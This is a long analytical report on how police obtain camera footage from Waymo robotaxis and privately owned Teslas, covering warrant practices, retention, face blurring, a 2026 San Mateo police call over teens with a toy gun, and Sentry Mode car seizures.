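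Two outside experts suspect a more self-interested motive. Josh Kolsrud, a defense attorney and former prosecutor, thinks Waymo may be trying to limit its liability. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who studies autonomous vehicles, thinks companies may fear that the footage would reveal "phantom braking", in which a car brakes suddenly for something that isn't there. Neither offered evidence that this had happened in the Phoenix cases. Robotaxi footage can embarrass its owner, though. Boing Boing quotes a local investigation that found a crash in Chandler in which a Waymo had caused other vehicles to collide without being hit itself. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive applies, since a company would decline an informal request whether it wanted to protect bystanders or itself.

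The cases suggest that Waymo footage helps most when a Waymo was part of the event. The man with the gun was confronting a Waymo's driver, the teenager in Mesa was trying to get into one of the cars, and the motorcyclist in Tempe had run into one. Passing Waymos produced an unreadable plate in 2019, nothing in the Yusufi case, and a usable clip in Los Angeles. These are only the cases that reporters found, and footage that ruled out a suspect would rarely make the news. But the pattern makes sense, because a car involved in an incident can film all of it, while a passing car films only a few seconds.

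### Whether Waymo insists on a warrant

According to some headlines, Waymo refuses to release footage without a warrant, a stricter policy than its co-chief executive described in 2025. Earlier and later statements also vary.

| Date | What Waymo said it requires | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A warrant | Phoenix New Times |
| 2022 | "Valid legal processes", "including securing and presenting a valid warrant" | ABC15 |
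| 2022 | "Valid legal processes", with a warrant as an example | Vice |
| 2023 | Generally a warrant or court order | The Star |
| 2025 | Nothing specific: it may disclose data to comply with "legal process, or governmental request" | Waymo's privacy policy |
| 2026 | Generally a warrant or court order | The Phoenix Focal |

Waymo's two statements from 2022 are nearly identical but differ in how they treat warrants. The one sent to ABC15 makes presenting a warrant sound like a required step, while the one sent to Vice mentions a warrant in parentheses, between "e.g." and "etc.", as one option among several. Some of the disagreement in the press thus comes from Waymo's own wording. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* again gave warrants and court orders as examples of formal legal requests.

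Waymo appears to require legal process as a rule and usually to get a warrant, but it has not promised to insist on one. How it responds to a subpoena is unclear. Its usual phrase, "a warrant or court order", leaves out subpoenas, but the word "generally" allows exceptions, and its privacy policy allows much more disclosure. Cruise was more explicit, telling Vice in 2022 that it shared footage in response to "a valid warrant or subpoena" and might do so voluntarily if public safety was at risk.

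In practice, Waymo seems to have been stricter about releasing street footage than its privacy policy requires. When reporters name the legal process behind a release, it is a search warrant. But these reports may underrepresent subpoenas, because reporters found many of the cases by searching court files. Warrants usually end up in those files, while agencies often send subpoenas directly to companies without filing them in court.

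Waymo's promise to challenge improper requests also covers overbroad ones. In 2023 it told Bloomberg that it tries to narrow such requests and sometimes objects to producing anything. Google describes its own practice in almost the same words. Reporters have documented informal requests that went unanswered, but no case in which Waymo fought a warrant. Bloomberg found that police got footage soon after every warrant it reviewed, including the one for hours of video in the Yusufi case. Waymo may have negotiated some of these requests down before complying, which outsiders would not see. But a company has limited room to refuse once a judge has signed a warrant, so such a policy mostly protects bystanders from requests that no judge has seen.

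### How often police ask

According to Gizmodo, WIRED reported in 2025 that Waymo doesn't disclose how often or in what circumstances it shares footage. Gizmodo also writes that Waymo now systematically informs the public when it receives requests for footage, but Gizmodo gives no example. Criminal Legal News says that Waymo publishes transparency reports, but it quotes no figures from them. WIRED's account is more credible, because a published count would be easy to cite and neither Gizmodo nor Criminal Legal News cites one.

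The only official figures that might include Waymo come from Google. In the first half of 2025, governments around the world sent Google nearly 290,000 requests for user information, and Google disclosed at least some data in more than 80% of cases. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (NPR, via Michigan Public, July 2026) says these figures cover all of Google's platforms, "including Waymo".

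Google's count of requests may not include warrants addressed to Waymo. Waymo says in its privacy policy that it and Google are "affiliated but independent companies" under Alphabet, and Google describes its procedures in terms of requests that Google LLC receives.

Even if Google's total includes requests to Waymo, readers can learn almost nothing about Waymo from it. If police had sent Waymo 500 requests in those six months, those requests would have made up less than 0.2% of the total. If the number had grown tenfold in the next six months, the increase would still have been only about 1.6% of the total. The disclosure rate is no more informative about how often Waymo complies, because it mostly reflects requests about things like email accounts, in dozens of legal systems.

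Police requests to other companies are only roughly comparable. Uber tells police that it "receives thousands of requests each year", but most of those presumably concern a rider, a driver or a trip rather than video of a street corner, because Uber asks officers to identify the account involved. Uber also has far more trips to ask about than Waymo does. Both differences would also apply to any count from Lyft. Requests to Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, are more like those to Waymo because they involve video of the street. But the owner of a Ring camera can agree to share a recording without a warrant, so a count of warrants would miss much of the footage that police receive. By 2023, thousands of agencies had subscribed to Ring's Neighbors app, where owners upload video voluntarily, and Amazon was asking police to make their requests there in public.

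Police had obtained at least nine warrants for Waymo footage in two of the company's markets by mid-2023. Bloomberg noted that others might be under seal, and its count didn't include requests made without a warrant. The true number could have been ten or several hundred.

The number of warrants has probably risen since. The Los Angeles fleet, for example, grew from roughly 300 cars in June 2025 to more than 900 in September 2026, and more detectives know that the video exists. The flyer in Mesa and the guide in San Francisco suggest that departments teach their officers to think of it. The video is also convenient to request, because a detective can write to one company with a team for such requests instead of visiting every shop on a street. These facts don't show how the number of warrants per thousand cars has changed, and it could be falling.

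Even an exact count of requests would not show how much footage of the public's movements police receive from the fleet. The warrant in the Yusufi case counts as one request, and so would a warrant for two minutes of video from one car, but the number of bystanders recorded could differ by a factor of hundreds. Outsiders would need to know how many hours of video Waymo handed over as well as how many times it did so.

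### The Los Angeles protests of June 2025

Two months after the Los Angeles police published their Waymo clip, protests broke out in the city against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On June 7 and 8, some protesters smashed Waymos, covered them with graffiti and set them on fire. Jalopnik's *Los Angeles Protestors Torch Waymos In Anti-ICE Action* counted five burned cars. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) cited a Waymo representative who said at least six had been damaged. Waymo suspended service downtown but kept about 300 cars running elsewhere in the city. De Guzman and Sutherland (2025) wrote in TIME that the burning white cars were among the most striking images of the protests.

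The protesters' reasons for choosing Waymos are less certain. The protests were not about the company, as a Verge article reposted by TechYes pointed out, although critics at the time drew attention to its cars' cameras and stored footage. Michigan Public says that those who vandalized the cars were "apparently" angry that police could use the video. That is plausible for some of them, but others may have chosen the cars simply because an empty car in the middle of the street is easy to burn and has no driver to hurt.

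The fear was reasonable, because the city's police had just shown that they could get footage from a Waymo and were willing to publish it. In San Francisco, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already sued the police for using a business district's live cameras to spy on protesters. Adam Schwartz, the group's senior staff attorney, told Vice in 2022 that fixed and moving cameras together posed a threat "greater than the sum of its parts". At a protest, for example, a street camera shows the crowd from one corner, while a robotaxi stuck in the crowd films the people around it at close range.

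There is no evidence that police used Waymo footage against the Los Angeles protesters, according to Michigan Public. But Gizmodo wrote that police had used the company's footage "during protest investigations", always with a warrant or subpoena. The article names no protest, police department or court case, so it is weak evidence for the claim.

The lack of evidence carries some weight, but it would carry more if Waymo published the requests it receives. Prosecutors generally have to show a defendant the evidence they plan to use, and a protester facing trial based on robotaxi video would have good reason to tell a reporter. After more than a year, such a case would probably have become public. But police could have secretly obtained video under seal and watched it to see who was in the crowd, without ever using it in court.

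## Two cases of 2026 from inside Waymo cars: a burglary and a call to the police

Most of the police requests for Waymo's recordings that reporters have found concern events on the street, but two cases from 2026 concern riders. In San Francisco, police asked Waymo for video of a burglar who had used one of its cars, and learned almost nothing from what they received. In San Mateo, a suburb to the south, Waymo staff watched two riders live and called the police themselves.

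### The getaway from the yoga studio

One night in January 2026, a man took a Waymo to Hot 8 Yoga in San Francisco's Marina district and broke in while the car waited. He came out less than three minutes later with an armload of activewear, put it in the trunk and rode off. According to Cassidy's June story in the San Francisco Chronicle, *Waymo getaway a likely S.F. first*, police thought he was probably the first person in the city to flee a crime in a self-driving car.

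The detective on the case, Sergeant Tim Faye, had expected the Waymo to make it easier to solve, since the cars are full of cameras and riders need an account with a credit card. In April, police served a warrant for the account information and the car's video. None of their evidence identified the burglar:

| Evidence | What police got | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo account | The account's details | They did not lead to the suspect |
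| Cabin footage | Nothing | Waymo no longer had it in April |
| Exterior footage | Video from the getaway car | Waymo had blurred the faces |
| Studio's security camera | Video of the break-in | It did not show the man's face |

Faye would not discuss the account in detail but said criminals often order such services with stolen information or a burner phone. *Thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* reports that the police had still not announced an arrest when Knutsson asked them for an update.

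A man who allegedly robbed a Los Angeles grocery store in 2025 was less successful at getting away in a Waymo. Officers were right behind the car, and it pulled itself over when they turned on their emergency lights. A suspect who isn't being followed may still escape in a Waymo if police take three months to ask about it.

### Whether Waymo had to blur the faces

Reports differ on why police received blurred video. Faye told the Chronicle that Waymo had kept the faces blurred for privacy reasons. Paul (2026) writes in *Police can’t find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo* that data privacy laws required the blurring, but he names no law, and neither does the Chronicle story he relies on. California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, lets businesses comply with court orders, so it would not have prevented Waymo from giving police a clear copy.

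Waymo's behavior elsewhere also suggests that the blurring is company policy. In Britain, it blurs clips even when the person requesting them is the one shown. It normally blurs license plates as well as faces, but after the fatal motorcycle crash in Tempe in 2025, it reportedly gave police the plate number of the car that fled. Such an exception would be hard to explain if a law required the blurring.

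Police may still be able to get the faces, depending on when Waymo blurs them. Software can't reliably restore a heavily blurred face because it only estimates the missing detail. San Francisco officers asked for an unblurred copy in two earlier burglary warrants, but Waymo can provide one only while it still has the original.

Commenters on Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi* guessed that the car blurs faces before uploading video. The Tempe case counts against this, since someone at Waymo could evidently read the plate. Waymo might keep unblurred video briefly, or only after crashes, and blur whatever it stores for longer. That would fit both cases, but Waymo has not confirmed it. Even unblurred video of the burglar might have shown little more than a man in a hoodie.

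### Whether a preservation request would have helped

Police could have asked Waymo to preserve the video as soon as they knew about the car. A preservation request, renewed once, would have covered the period from January until the April warrant. But Congress wrote the rule on these requests for communications and data-storage companies, so Waymo could have argued that it did not apply to a taxi's cabin camera. Police could have avoided that question by getting a warrant early.

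Either step would have worked only if Waymo still had the video. The Chronicle doesn't mention a preservation request. Some Slashdot readers blamed the police for the delay, while others pointed out that nobody outside the department knew when detectives had learned that the car was a Waymo. But the studio's recording shows the Waymo dropping the man off and waiting for him, so if officers watched it in the first days, they knew enough to write to the company then.

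The cabin video would probably have been the best evidence in the case, because the man sat near a camera on the way to the studio and on the way back, perhaps without his hood up. Police would still have needed someone to recognize him, since Waymo says it doesn't use facial recognition.

An early request could also have made the trip records more useful. Waymo logs where each ride begins and ends, so with those addresses in January, detectives could have looked for security cameras near where he got out. By April, many shops and homeowners would have recorded over their video.

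### The stop in San Mateo

At about 2:10 p.m. on July 6, 2026, a Waymo representative called the San Mateo police and said that two people were shooting out of one of the company's cars and seemed intoxicated, according to *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (Phan, 2026). The representative described a black firearm that the riders passed back and forth and hid from passersby. Police spokesperson Jeanine Luna says in KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) that the firearm also appeared to recoil.

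Waymo sent the car to a shopping center parking lot and disabled it. The company told the riders that the car was having trouble, which Luna called a ruse to give officers time to get into position. At least five officers then approached with weapons raised, along with a police dog, according to a police video described in Petrow-Cohen's (2026) *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*. Some officers had stun guns, and 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking* describes several with guns drawn.

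Two 15-year-old boys were in the car with an open container of alcohol and a painted-over toy gun. The gun fired Orbeez, soft beads swollen with water, which had injured no one. Police released the boys to their parents without arresting them, asked Waymo for the cabin footage and left the decision on charges to the district attorney.

Luna defended the response as "wholly appropriate" for a report of a firearm fired from a moving vehicle. She said the boys could have left the car at any time. The doors were unlocked, but the boys had been given a false reason why the car had stopped and had no obvious reason to get out.

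Waymo's call is easy to defend, because a black gun recoiling at a car window looks like a drive-by shooting. But the call was mistaken, and armed officers approached two boys with a toy because of what someone had seen through a cabin camera.

### How Waymo noticed the boys

Waymo has not explained how it found out. According to Michigan Public, police said Waymo's systems had detected behavior that set off a "safety response". But Luna told Phan she wasn't sure what had alerted the company. Waymo did not answer the Associated Press's question about this, according to Ding's *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026). The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) says the cabin cameras had flagged what looked like a real firearm, but cites no source.

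Something other than the gun may have prompted the alert. Waymo's support agents contact riders when the car detects an unbuckled seat belt, and a bystander's photos showed the boys hanging out of the windows. The company also uses cabin cameras and machine-learning models to flag riders who may be breaking its rules, according to *Waymo is carding some riders. It's a new form of flattery* (2026). Agents then sometimes ask riders their age, including one who answered 31 in a TikTok video. A passerby could also have complained.

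Any of these could have led an agent to open the live video, which Waymo says its support staff may do "in more urgent circumstances". The account police received, of a gun going up and down and passing between two people, sounds like a person describing a video. So software may have drawn attention to the car, but a person probably decided that the riders had a firearm.

The boys should not have been riding alone. Waymo lets minors ride alone only with teen accounts in the Phoenix and Nashville areas, according to its *Fully autonomous FAQs*. In California, riders under 18 must ride with an adult account holder.

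Two months earlier, in May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's transport regulator, had asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied minors out of its cars. Waymo's answer included "in-vehicle detection and intervention", according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The commission approved the plan in August. The only two protests, from San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee, were about blocked streets, lost taxi jobs and the lack of local control, not cameras.

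A regulator that wants minors kept out of driverless cars is in effect asking the operator to check everyone who gets in. Software could do most of this without storing video. In doubtful cases, an agent would still look at the rider and ask their age, and some of those riders will be adults.

### When the company calls the police

When police seek a search warrant for a recording, a judge decides whether they may see it. But in San Mateo, Waymo's staff watched the riders before any officer knew about them. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government, generally does not cover what a company does on its own initiative. Waymo's privacy policy is also broad enough to allow its staff to call the police.

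Mehta, in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You*, considers the call to the police a bigger step than handing over old footage, because the cameras helped set off the police response in real time. Any outside check also comes afterward, since nobody reviews a phone call before officers set out.

A Waymo representative also kept officers informed while they were on their way, held the car for them and spoke with them through the car's communication system during the stop. By then, the company was taking part in a police operation. US courts sometimes treat a private party as acting for the government when police direct or encourage its search, so it could matter whether Waymo or the police thought of the ruse. Luna's account suggests that Waymo did. The officers' later request for cabin footage was an ordinary police demand, though KTVU doesn't say whether they had a warrant.

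Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, compares the cabin cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the rearview mirror. He thinks Waymo has a compelling interest in protecting its cars and that some supervision makes sense. The comparison fits the San Mateo call, since a driver who saw a gun in the back seat would also call the police. It fits stored video less well, because police can question a driver about a passenger from last month but can't replay what he saw.

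Waymo's rules also apply to thousands of taxis, unlike a driver's decision about one. Its agents call 911 about apparent crimes, which could include a gun at the window or a 17-year-old with a beer. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the case may leave passengers wondering what triggers a police intervention.

Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology at MIT, notes that carriers such as Waymo may already have legal duties to report a danger or protect people from it. He worries that companies could use such duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data on everyone, for unspecified purposes. The San Mateo case does little to justify such collection, because Waymo needed someone to see the live video to make the call but did not need an archive of other people's rides.

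Nobody outside Waymo knows how often it reports riders to the police. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) says that the San Mateo case was not the first, but relies on a Reddit post about two men the year before. A transparency report would not necessarily help, because here Waymo contacted the police on its own initiative.

### Short retention and lost evidence

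In the November 2025 version of its privacy policy, Waymo says it keeps names, email addresses and trip histories for as long as an account is active. It may keep other information to resolve disputes, conduct investigations, improve its products, address safety concerns or prevent fraud. The policy sets no separate period for cabin video, so a rider can't tell how long Waymo will keep a recording of the trip.

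In the burglary case, Waymo had deleted the cabin video from January by some point in April, so it kept that video for less than four months. It still had exterior footage from the same ride at least two months afterward. This suggests that Waymo keeps footage of bystanders longer than footage of its riders, though with the bystanders' faces blurred. However, this is only one ride, and Waymo could have set aside the exterior footage for some other reason.

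Cruise was similarly vague about storage, telling riders that it might keep a recording for as long as it needed to meet legal obligations, resolve disputes or enforce agreements. But Cruise's *Cameras inside the car for safety and support* describes live viewing during support calls, which is a clearer guide to when someone might be watching than Waymo's phrase "urgent circumstances".

Deleting cabin video quickly protects the many riders who have done nothing wrong, because hackers can't steal a deleted recording, employees can't browse it and police can't demand it. It also leaves an occasional burglary unsolved. That may seem acceptable when the stolen goods are men's shorts, but it would seem less so after an assault in the back seat that the victim took months to report.

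The lost video might also have cleared someone, as Waymo footage did in the Mesa kidnapping case. If the burglar had opened the account with another person's name and credit card, that person would be the obvious suspect, and cabin video showing somebody else in the seat would be the best proof of their innocence.

Short retention can hurt an innocent suspect more than it hurts a detective who acts promptly. Police can ask a company to preserve evidence while they prepare a warrant, but a wrongly accused person may not hear of the accusation until months later, after the company has deleted the video.

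An operator could quickly delete recordings of ordinary trips and keep only those of trips in which something went wrong. That policy would have preserved the San Mateo video, because Waymo knew about the incident as it happened. It would probably not have preserved the recording of the burglar's ride, because an ordinary customer might also get out, come back and put some clothes in the trunk. If operators had to publish a retention limit, as one proposed rule would require, police and defense lawyers would at least know how quickly they had to request a recording.

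### What riders know and accept

Few Americans have been filmed in a robotaxi. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll of 5,119 US adults, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, July 2026). When asked how comfortable they would be in one, 7% said very or extremely comfortable and 71% said not too or not at all comfortable. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points.

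The Miami Herald reports a higher figure, about 10%, from a Gallup poll in October 2025. Question wording may explain some of the gap. Pew Research Center (2026) asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had tried it once on vacation might well answer no.

In a survey of 8,567 people by the University of Texas's TBD National Center, past riders were about three times as likely as other people to feel comfortable riding alone. Riding may reassure people, but those who are already comfortable are also more likely to try it. Pew asked about experience and comfort, not cameras, so its results can't show whether people accept being filmed.

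Two interview studies come closer. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China in October and November 2025 and took 22 rides themselves. The interviewees were 19 to 29 years old, and 16 had used Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. They tended to treat the cars as semi-private. One woman felt freer to speak her mind than in a car with a driver, which fits Raicu's remark that the absence of another person makes a car seem private.

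Most were indifferent to the recording. Some thought their lives too dull to be worth watching, and one said he avoided saying anything private in the car. They worried more about leaks than about the collection, and accepted cameras for finding lost items, keeping passengers safe or catching people who smoked.

Some of this acceptance came from not knowing how the cameras worked. One man believed the cabin camera was only for calls and recorded nothing, which Deng and He described as a misunderstanding. Another wanted to know whether staff could look into any car at any time or only after something had gone wrong, a question the San Mateo case also raises about Waymo.

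American drivers gave similar answers about their own cars. For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 people who regularly drove partly automated cars, 12 of them Teslas. Only three had specific privacy concerns about the cars. The others mostly trusted the manufacturer, thought the technology needed the data, or reasoned that their phones and Google already had all their information. Several defended cabin cameras by saying that the car has to see the road, which only justifies exterior cameras.

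These people had chosen their cars and used them at least three times a week, so they were probably more at ease with the technology than most people. They were also drivers, not robotaxi passengers. Perry and Ammari acknowledge that interviews can understate privacy concerns, because people think of more specific worries when an interviewer describes a particular use of their data. Neither study presented its participants with a case like San Mateo, in which a company watches the back seat and calls the police.

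Perry and Ammari interpret the indifference as "digital resignation", which means giving up on privacy because one sees no way to protect it. Some of the evidence supports them. Tesla drivers who wanted the test version of its self-driving software had to accept the cabin camera, and one of Deng and He's interviewees said he couldn't realistically opt out either. But Perry and Ammari concede that some drivers may think the trade is worthwhile.

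Acquisti doubts that robotaxi passengers give informed consent, because it isn't clear how much companies remind them of the monitoring, and companies probably don't tell them everything about how they will use the data. He also disputes that passengers have to be monitored, since operators could install privacy-preserving technology. A seat-belt sensor, for example, can detect an unbuckled rider without a camera. But Waymo could not use it to identify who had slashed the cushions, which is Schneier's example of why an operator would want to review the footage.

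## Tesla: a camera network on privately owned cars

Unlike a robotaxi, which films its riders during a trip, a Tesla can keep filming the street after its owner parks and walks away. Tesla had several million cars in use by 2023, roughly a thousand times as many as Waymo has now. Owners keep most of the video, so police who want it usually have to get it from them rather than from a fleet operator.

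### What the cars record and who has it

Tesla installed the cameras for driver assistance. According to Electrek's *Tesla cars are now used like CCTV cameras by Oakland police* (2024), it added Sentry Mode after a wave of break-ins in California in 2018 and 2019. The feature uses the cameras to monitor the area around a parked, locked car. If someone leans on the car, Sentry Mode flickers the headlights, shows on the touchscreen that the cameras are recording and saves a clip. If someone breaks a window, it also sounds an alarm and alerts the owner's phone, according to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*. Owners can also watch live from their phones, over an encrypted connection that Tesla says it cannot access.

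A Tesla parked opposite a crime scene often has no video of the crime. The owner must have turned on Sentry Mode and plugged in a USB drive. Without the drive, the car sends alerts but saves nothing that anyone can watch later. Sentry Mode also switches off once the battery falls to 20%, except at Tesla's own charging stations, according to Tesla's *Vehicle Safety and Security Features*. Even when Sentry Mode is on, the car saves a clip only if something triggers it. Owners can let the cameras help detect events or, as Tesla's *Sentry Mode* describes, limit saved clips to physical threats to the car. With the second setting, a shooting across the street would probably leave no clip.

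A dashcam function records to the same USB drive while the car is moving. It keeps up to an hour of recent video and overwrites it unless the driver saves it. According to Tesla's *USB Drive Requirements for Recording Videos*, each saved clip contains six videos, each from a different camera, and the touchscreen lists clips by place and time. Anyone with access to the car can easily find the right minute this way, but nobody can use this method to search the drives of a million cars.

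Tesla itself receives only short clips:

| Recording | Who has it | Link to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Mode and dashcam video | The owner, on the USB drive | Stored in the car |
| Clips of up to 30 seconds from a crash or airbag deployment | Tesla | Linked to the vehicle identification number |
| Clips of up to 30 seconds for training driving software, if the owner agrees | Tesla | None, according to Tesla |

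Police can ask the owner for video, seize the car with a warrant, or ask Tesla for the little video it has. Tesla asks owners for permission to collect training clips, but nobody asks the bystanders who appear in them.

### Towing a car for its video

In August 2024, Rachel Swan of the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Bay Area police had begun looking for parked Teslas at crime scenes. Oakland police sought at least three times in July and August to tow a Tesla as evidence, according to the excerpt in Super Punch's *Police officers commonly seek video from bystander Teslas* (2024). They needed one court order to seize the car and a second to get its video.

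One of the cars was a Model X near a beauty supply shop where someone was shot dead on July 13. Its cameras recorded the shooting, and the video contributed to murder charges against two suspects, according to Putman's *Calif. police are using search warrants to obtain video evidence of crimes*. Tangermann's *Police Searching for Teslas Near Crimes to Seize Their Camera Footage* describes what is probably the same case and says the warrant covered three vehicles.

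Another Tesla belonged to a tourist from Calgary, who had parked at a hotel near Oakland's airport. A man had died nearby of gunshot and stab wounds, and police couldn't find the car's owner. Officer Kevin Godchaux asked a judge for permission to seize the car, writing that he knew Teslas "contain external surveillance cameras" to protect drivers against theft and liability, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Oakland Police Attempt to Seize Canadian’s Tesla*. The tourist came back as a crew was loading his car onto a tow truck. He offered police the video, and they let him keep the car.

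The published part of Godchaux's affidavit would fit any Tesla parked near any crime, much as the Waymo warrant in the Yusufi case would fit any Waymo driving past one. It does not mention whether Sentry Mode was on or whether the car had a USB drive. A parked car has one advantage over a passing robotaxi as a source of video, since it may have faced the scene the whole time. An officer could also check for Sentry Mode on the spot. When a stranger approaches a Tesla in Sentry Mode, its lights flash and its screen announces the recording, according to Gault (2026) in *Tesla's 'Security Protocols' Stopped DHS From Installing a Tracking Device*. If judges asked for that observation before signing a warrant, fewer owners would lose a car that had recorded nothing.

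Police have a reasonable argument for acting fast, because an owner can delete every clip from the touchscreen or drive away, and the car deletes the oldest Sentry clips when the USB drive runs short of space. Ben Therriault, president of the police officers' association in nearby Richmond, said that officers usually get the owner's consent but sometimes need to tow the car when they can't find the owner. But an officer could instead wait beside the car or ask the judge for a warrant covering only the USB drive.

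The car's owner is not a suspect. Saira Hussain, a staff attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the practice makes people who are "not involved at all" targets of investigations. A warrant is not invalid merely because the owner is not a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court let police search a student newspaper for photographs of a protest even though they suspected nobody on its staff. Unlike the newspaper, which kept its offices, a tourist whose car is towed may have no way to get home.

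Techdirt's *Cops Are Starting To Tow Away Teslas To ‘Secure’ Recordings* (2024) accepts towing as a last resort and praises warrants for leaving a paper trail. But it predicts that towing will become the default as other carmakers add cameras, and that some officers will eventually skip the warrant. Two years later, the evidence for these predictions is thin. In June 2026 the Chronicle, as quoted on Slashdot, wrote that police "at times" still got warrants to tow such cars. This shows that the practice has lasted, but not that it has become routine.

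A 2026 software update may make it less useful for police to seize only the drive. Cars with the update encrypt dashcam clips by default, and "only your vehicle can view them" unless the owner decrypts them, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.4*. Teslarati's *Tesla improves Dashcam playback with awesome addition* reports that the encryption key is tied to the owner's Tesla account. Encryption protects an owner whose drive is stolen, but it also gives a detective who can't find the owner a new reason to take the whole car, since the car can play the clips. Police might also demand the key from Tesla. The company may be able to produce it, because a Tesla website supplies the key when an owner signs in to view clips on a computer. Tesla does not address this in its instructions.

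### What owners and Tesla hand over

Many owners are glad to share their video, particularly when they are the victim. Electrek reports that a woman who keyed Alan Tweedie's Model 3 turned herself in after his Sentry Mode video spread online. The Calgary tourist also volunteered his video, but he had little choice because his car was halfway onto a tow truck. In both cases, the owner decided whether to share video of everyone else the cameras had recorded.

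Tesla itself helped police after a Cybertruck pickup exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025. Sheriff Kevin McMahill publicly thanked Musk for video from Tesla's charging stations and for information about how the truck had locked after the blast. Tesla could provide the video even though Sentry Mode video is stored locally, because the cameras were at the charging stations, not on anyone's car. In the first hours after an explosion, when police can't rule out a second one, few people would want a company to wait for a warrant.

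The case also points to a gap in Tesla's assurances about location. Tesla writes in its privacy notice that it does not keep a history of where owners have been, but it lists "Supercharger history" among the information in a customer's account. A driver on a road trip has to charge every few hours, so a list of those stops gives a good outline of the route.

Under its *Legal Process Guidelines*, Tesla requires legal process or the customer's consent before it gives police customer data, except in emergencies, and it asks police to name a particular customer or product. That seems to rule out a reverse request for every Tesla near a crime scene, and Tesla could not answer one with Sentry Mode video anyway. A preservation request cannot replace towing the car, because Tesla preserves only a snapshot of account details. Like Waymo's, Tesla's privacy notice is looser than its guidelines for police.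 In the notice, Tesla reserves the right to share information, at its sole discretion, to stop activity that it considers illegal or "unethical".

Sentry Mode can also hinder the police. In October 2025, an agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, got a warrant to put a tracking device on a suspected drug trafficker's Tesla in Milwaukee. The agent later told the court that "security protocols active on Tesla" had prevented the installation. The agent did not name the protocols in the filing, but Gault suspects Sentry Mode, which would have filmed anyone crouching beside the car and might have alerted its owner. The investigation went ahead without the tracker, and a task force arrested the man and 17 others the following May. He has pleaded not guilty.

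### Employees who shared customers' video

Owners lose control of a clip once it reaches Tesla. The company employed hundreds of people to label objects in customers' video, such as pedestrians and garage doors, to teach its driving software what they look like. *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin, 2023), a Reuters report, describes how groups of employees passed some of this material around for fun between 2019 and 2022. Nine former employees described the sharing. One recalled a video of a naked man approaching a car, and another said that a clip of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle had spread through an office in San Mateo "like wildfire". Employees also found video of a garage containing a submersible car from a James Bond film, which belonged to Musk.

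Tesla told customers that their recordings were anonymous, but seven of the former employees said the software they used at work could show where a recording was made, which might well be the owner's home. Some video seemed to come from cars that were parked and switched off. Tesla had collected such video from owners who agreed to it, but later stopped.

Stecklow and colleagues contacted more than 300 former employees, of whom just over a dozen answered questions, all anonymously. They obtained none of the images and could not establish how common the sharing was or whether it had ended. Some former employees had seen colleagues share images only for work. The accounts are still good evidence that the practice existed, because they match on details such as the chat software and the jokes. Managers sometimes acted against image sharing in public channels, and employees then continued it in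 private chats.

A week later, two US senators, Markey and Blumenthal (2023), wrote to Musk to ask whether executives had known. Henry Yeh, who owned a Model Y, sued Tesla on behalf of its customers and later added his one-year-old son to the case. Tesla replied that Yeh had agreed to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a trial, when he bought the car. *Tesla Privacy Lawsuit Sent to Arbitration* reports that the company also argued that he had not alleged that anyone had looked at video from his own car. It is hard for any customer to find out whether someone has looked at their video.

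In October 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent both claims to arbitration in *Yeh v. Tesla, Inc.* (2023). Law360's *Tesla Owner, Minor Son Ordered To Arbitrate Claims Over Vehicle Video Access* (2023) reports that the son had signed nothing, but the judge held that equitable estoppel bound him to his father's agreement. Equitable estoppel stops someone from relying on a contract's benefits while rejecting its burdens. National Law Review reports that another court has since cited the decision in holding that parents can bind their children this way when they buy consumer goods.

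The ruling settled where Yeh could bring his claims, but not whether Tesla had violated anyone's privacy. A cyclist in one of the crash videos has no contract with Tesla and might be able to sue in open court, but would first have to learn that the video exists.

### The Dutch inquiry into Sentry Mode

European regulators paid more attention to the people outside the car. The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated Sentry Mode because it originally filmed continuously around the parked car and kept an hour of video at a time. Katja Mur, a board member of the authority, pointed out that someone could park the car in front of a window and spy on the people inside.

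After the inquiry began, Tesla turned the cameras off by default, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Tesla makes camera settings more privacy-friendly after AP investigates* (2023). If the owner turns them on, they save at most ten minutes of footage, according to DataEthics.eu's *Tesla Makes Camera Settings More Privacy-Friendly*. The headlights now flash to alert passersby when filming begins. The authority closed the case in February 2023 without a fine, as The Star's *Dutch watchdog decides against fine after Tesla alters security cameras* (2023) reported.

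A software update can change the default on cars that people already own, which protects bystanders even when an owner never opens the settings menu. The change can also be limited to certain countries. In its European manual, Tesla attributes the ten-minute limit to EU privacy requirements, so American owners presumably don't have it. According to the same manual, the car saves video only when it or a camera detects a security event, and deletes the rest when the owner gets back in, so a Dutch detective would often find nothing on the drive.

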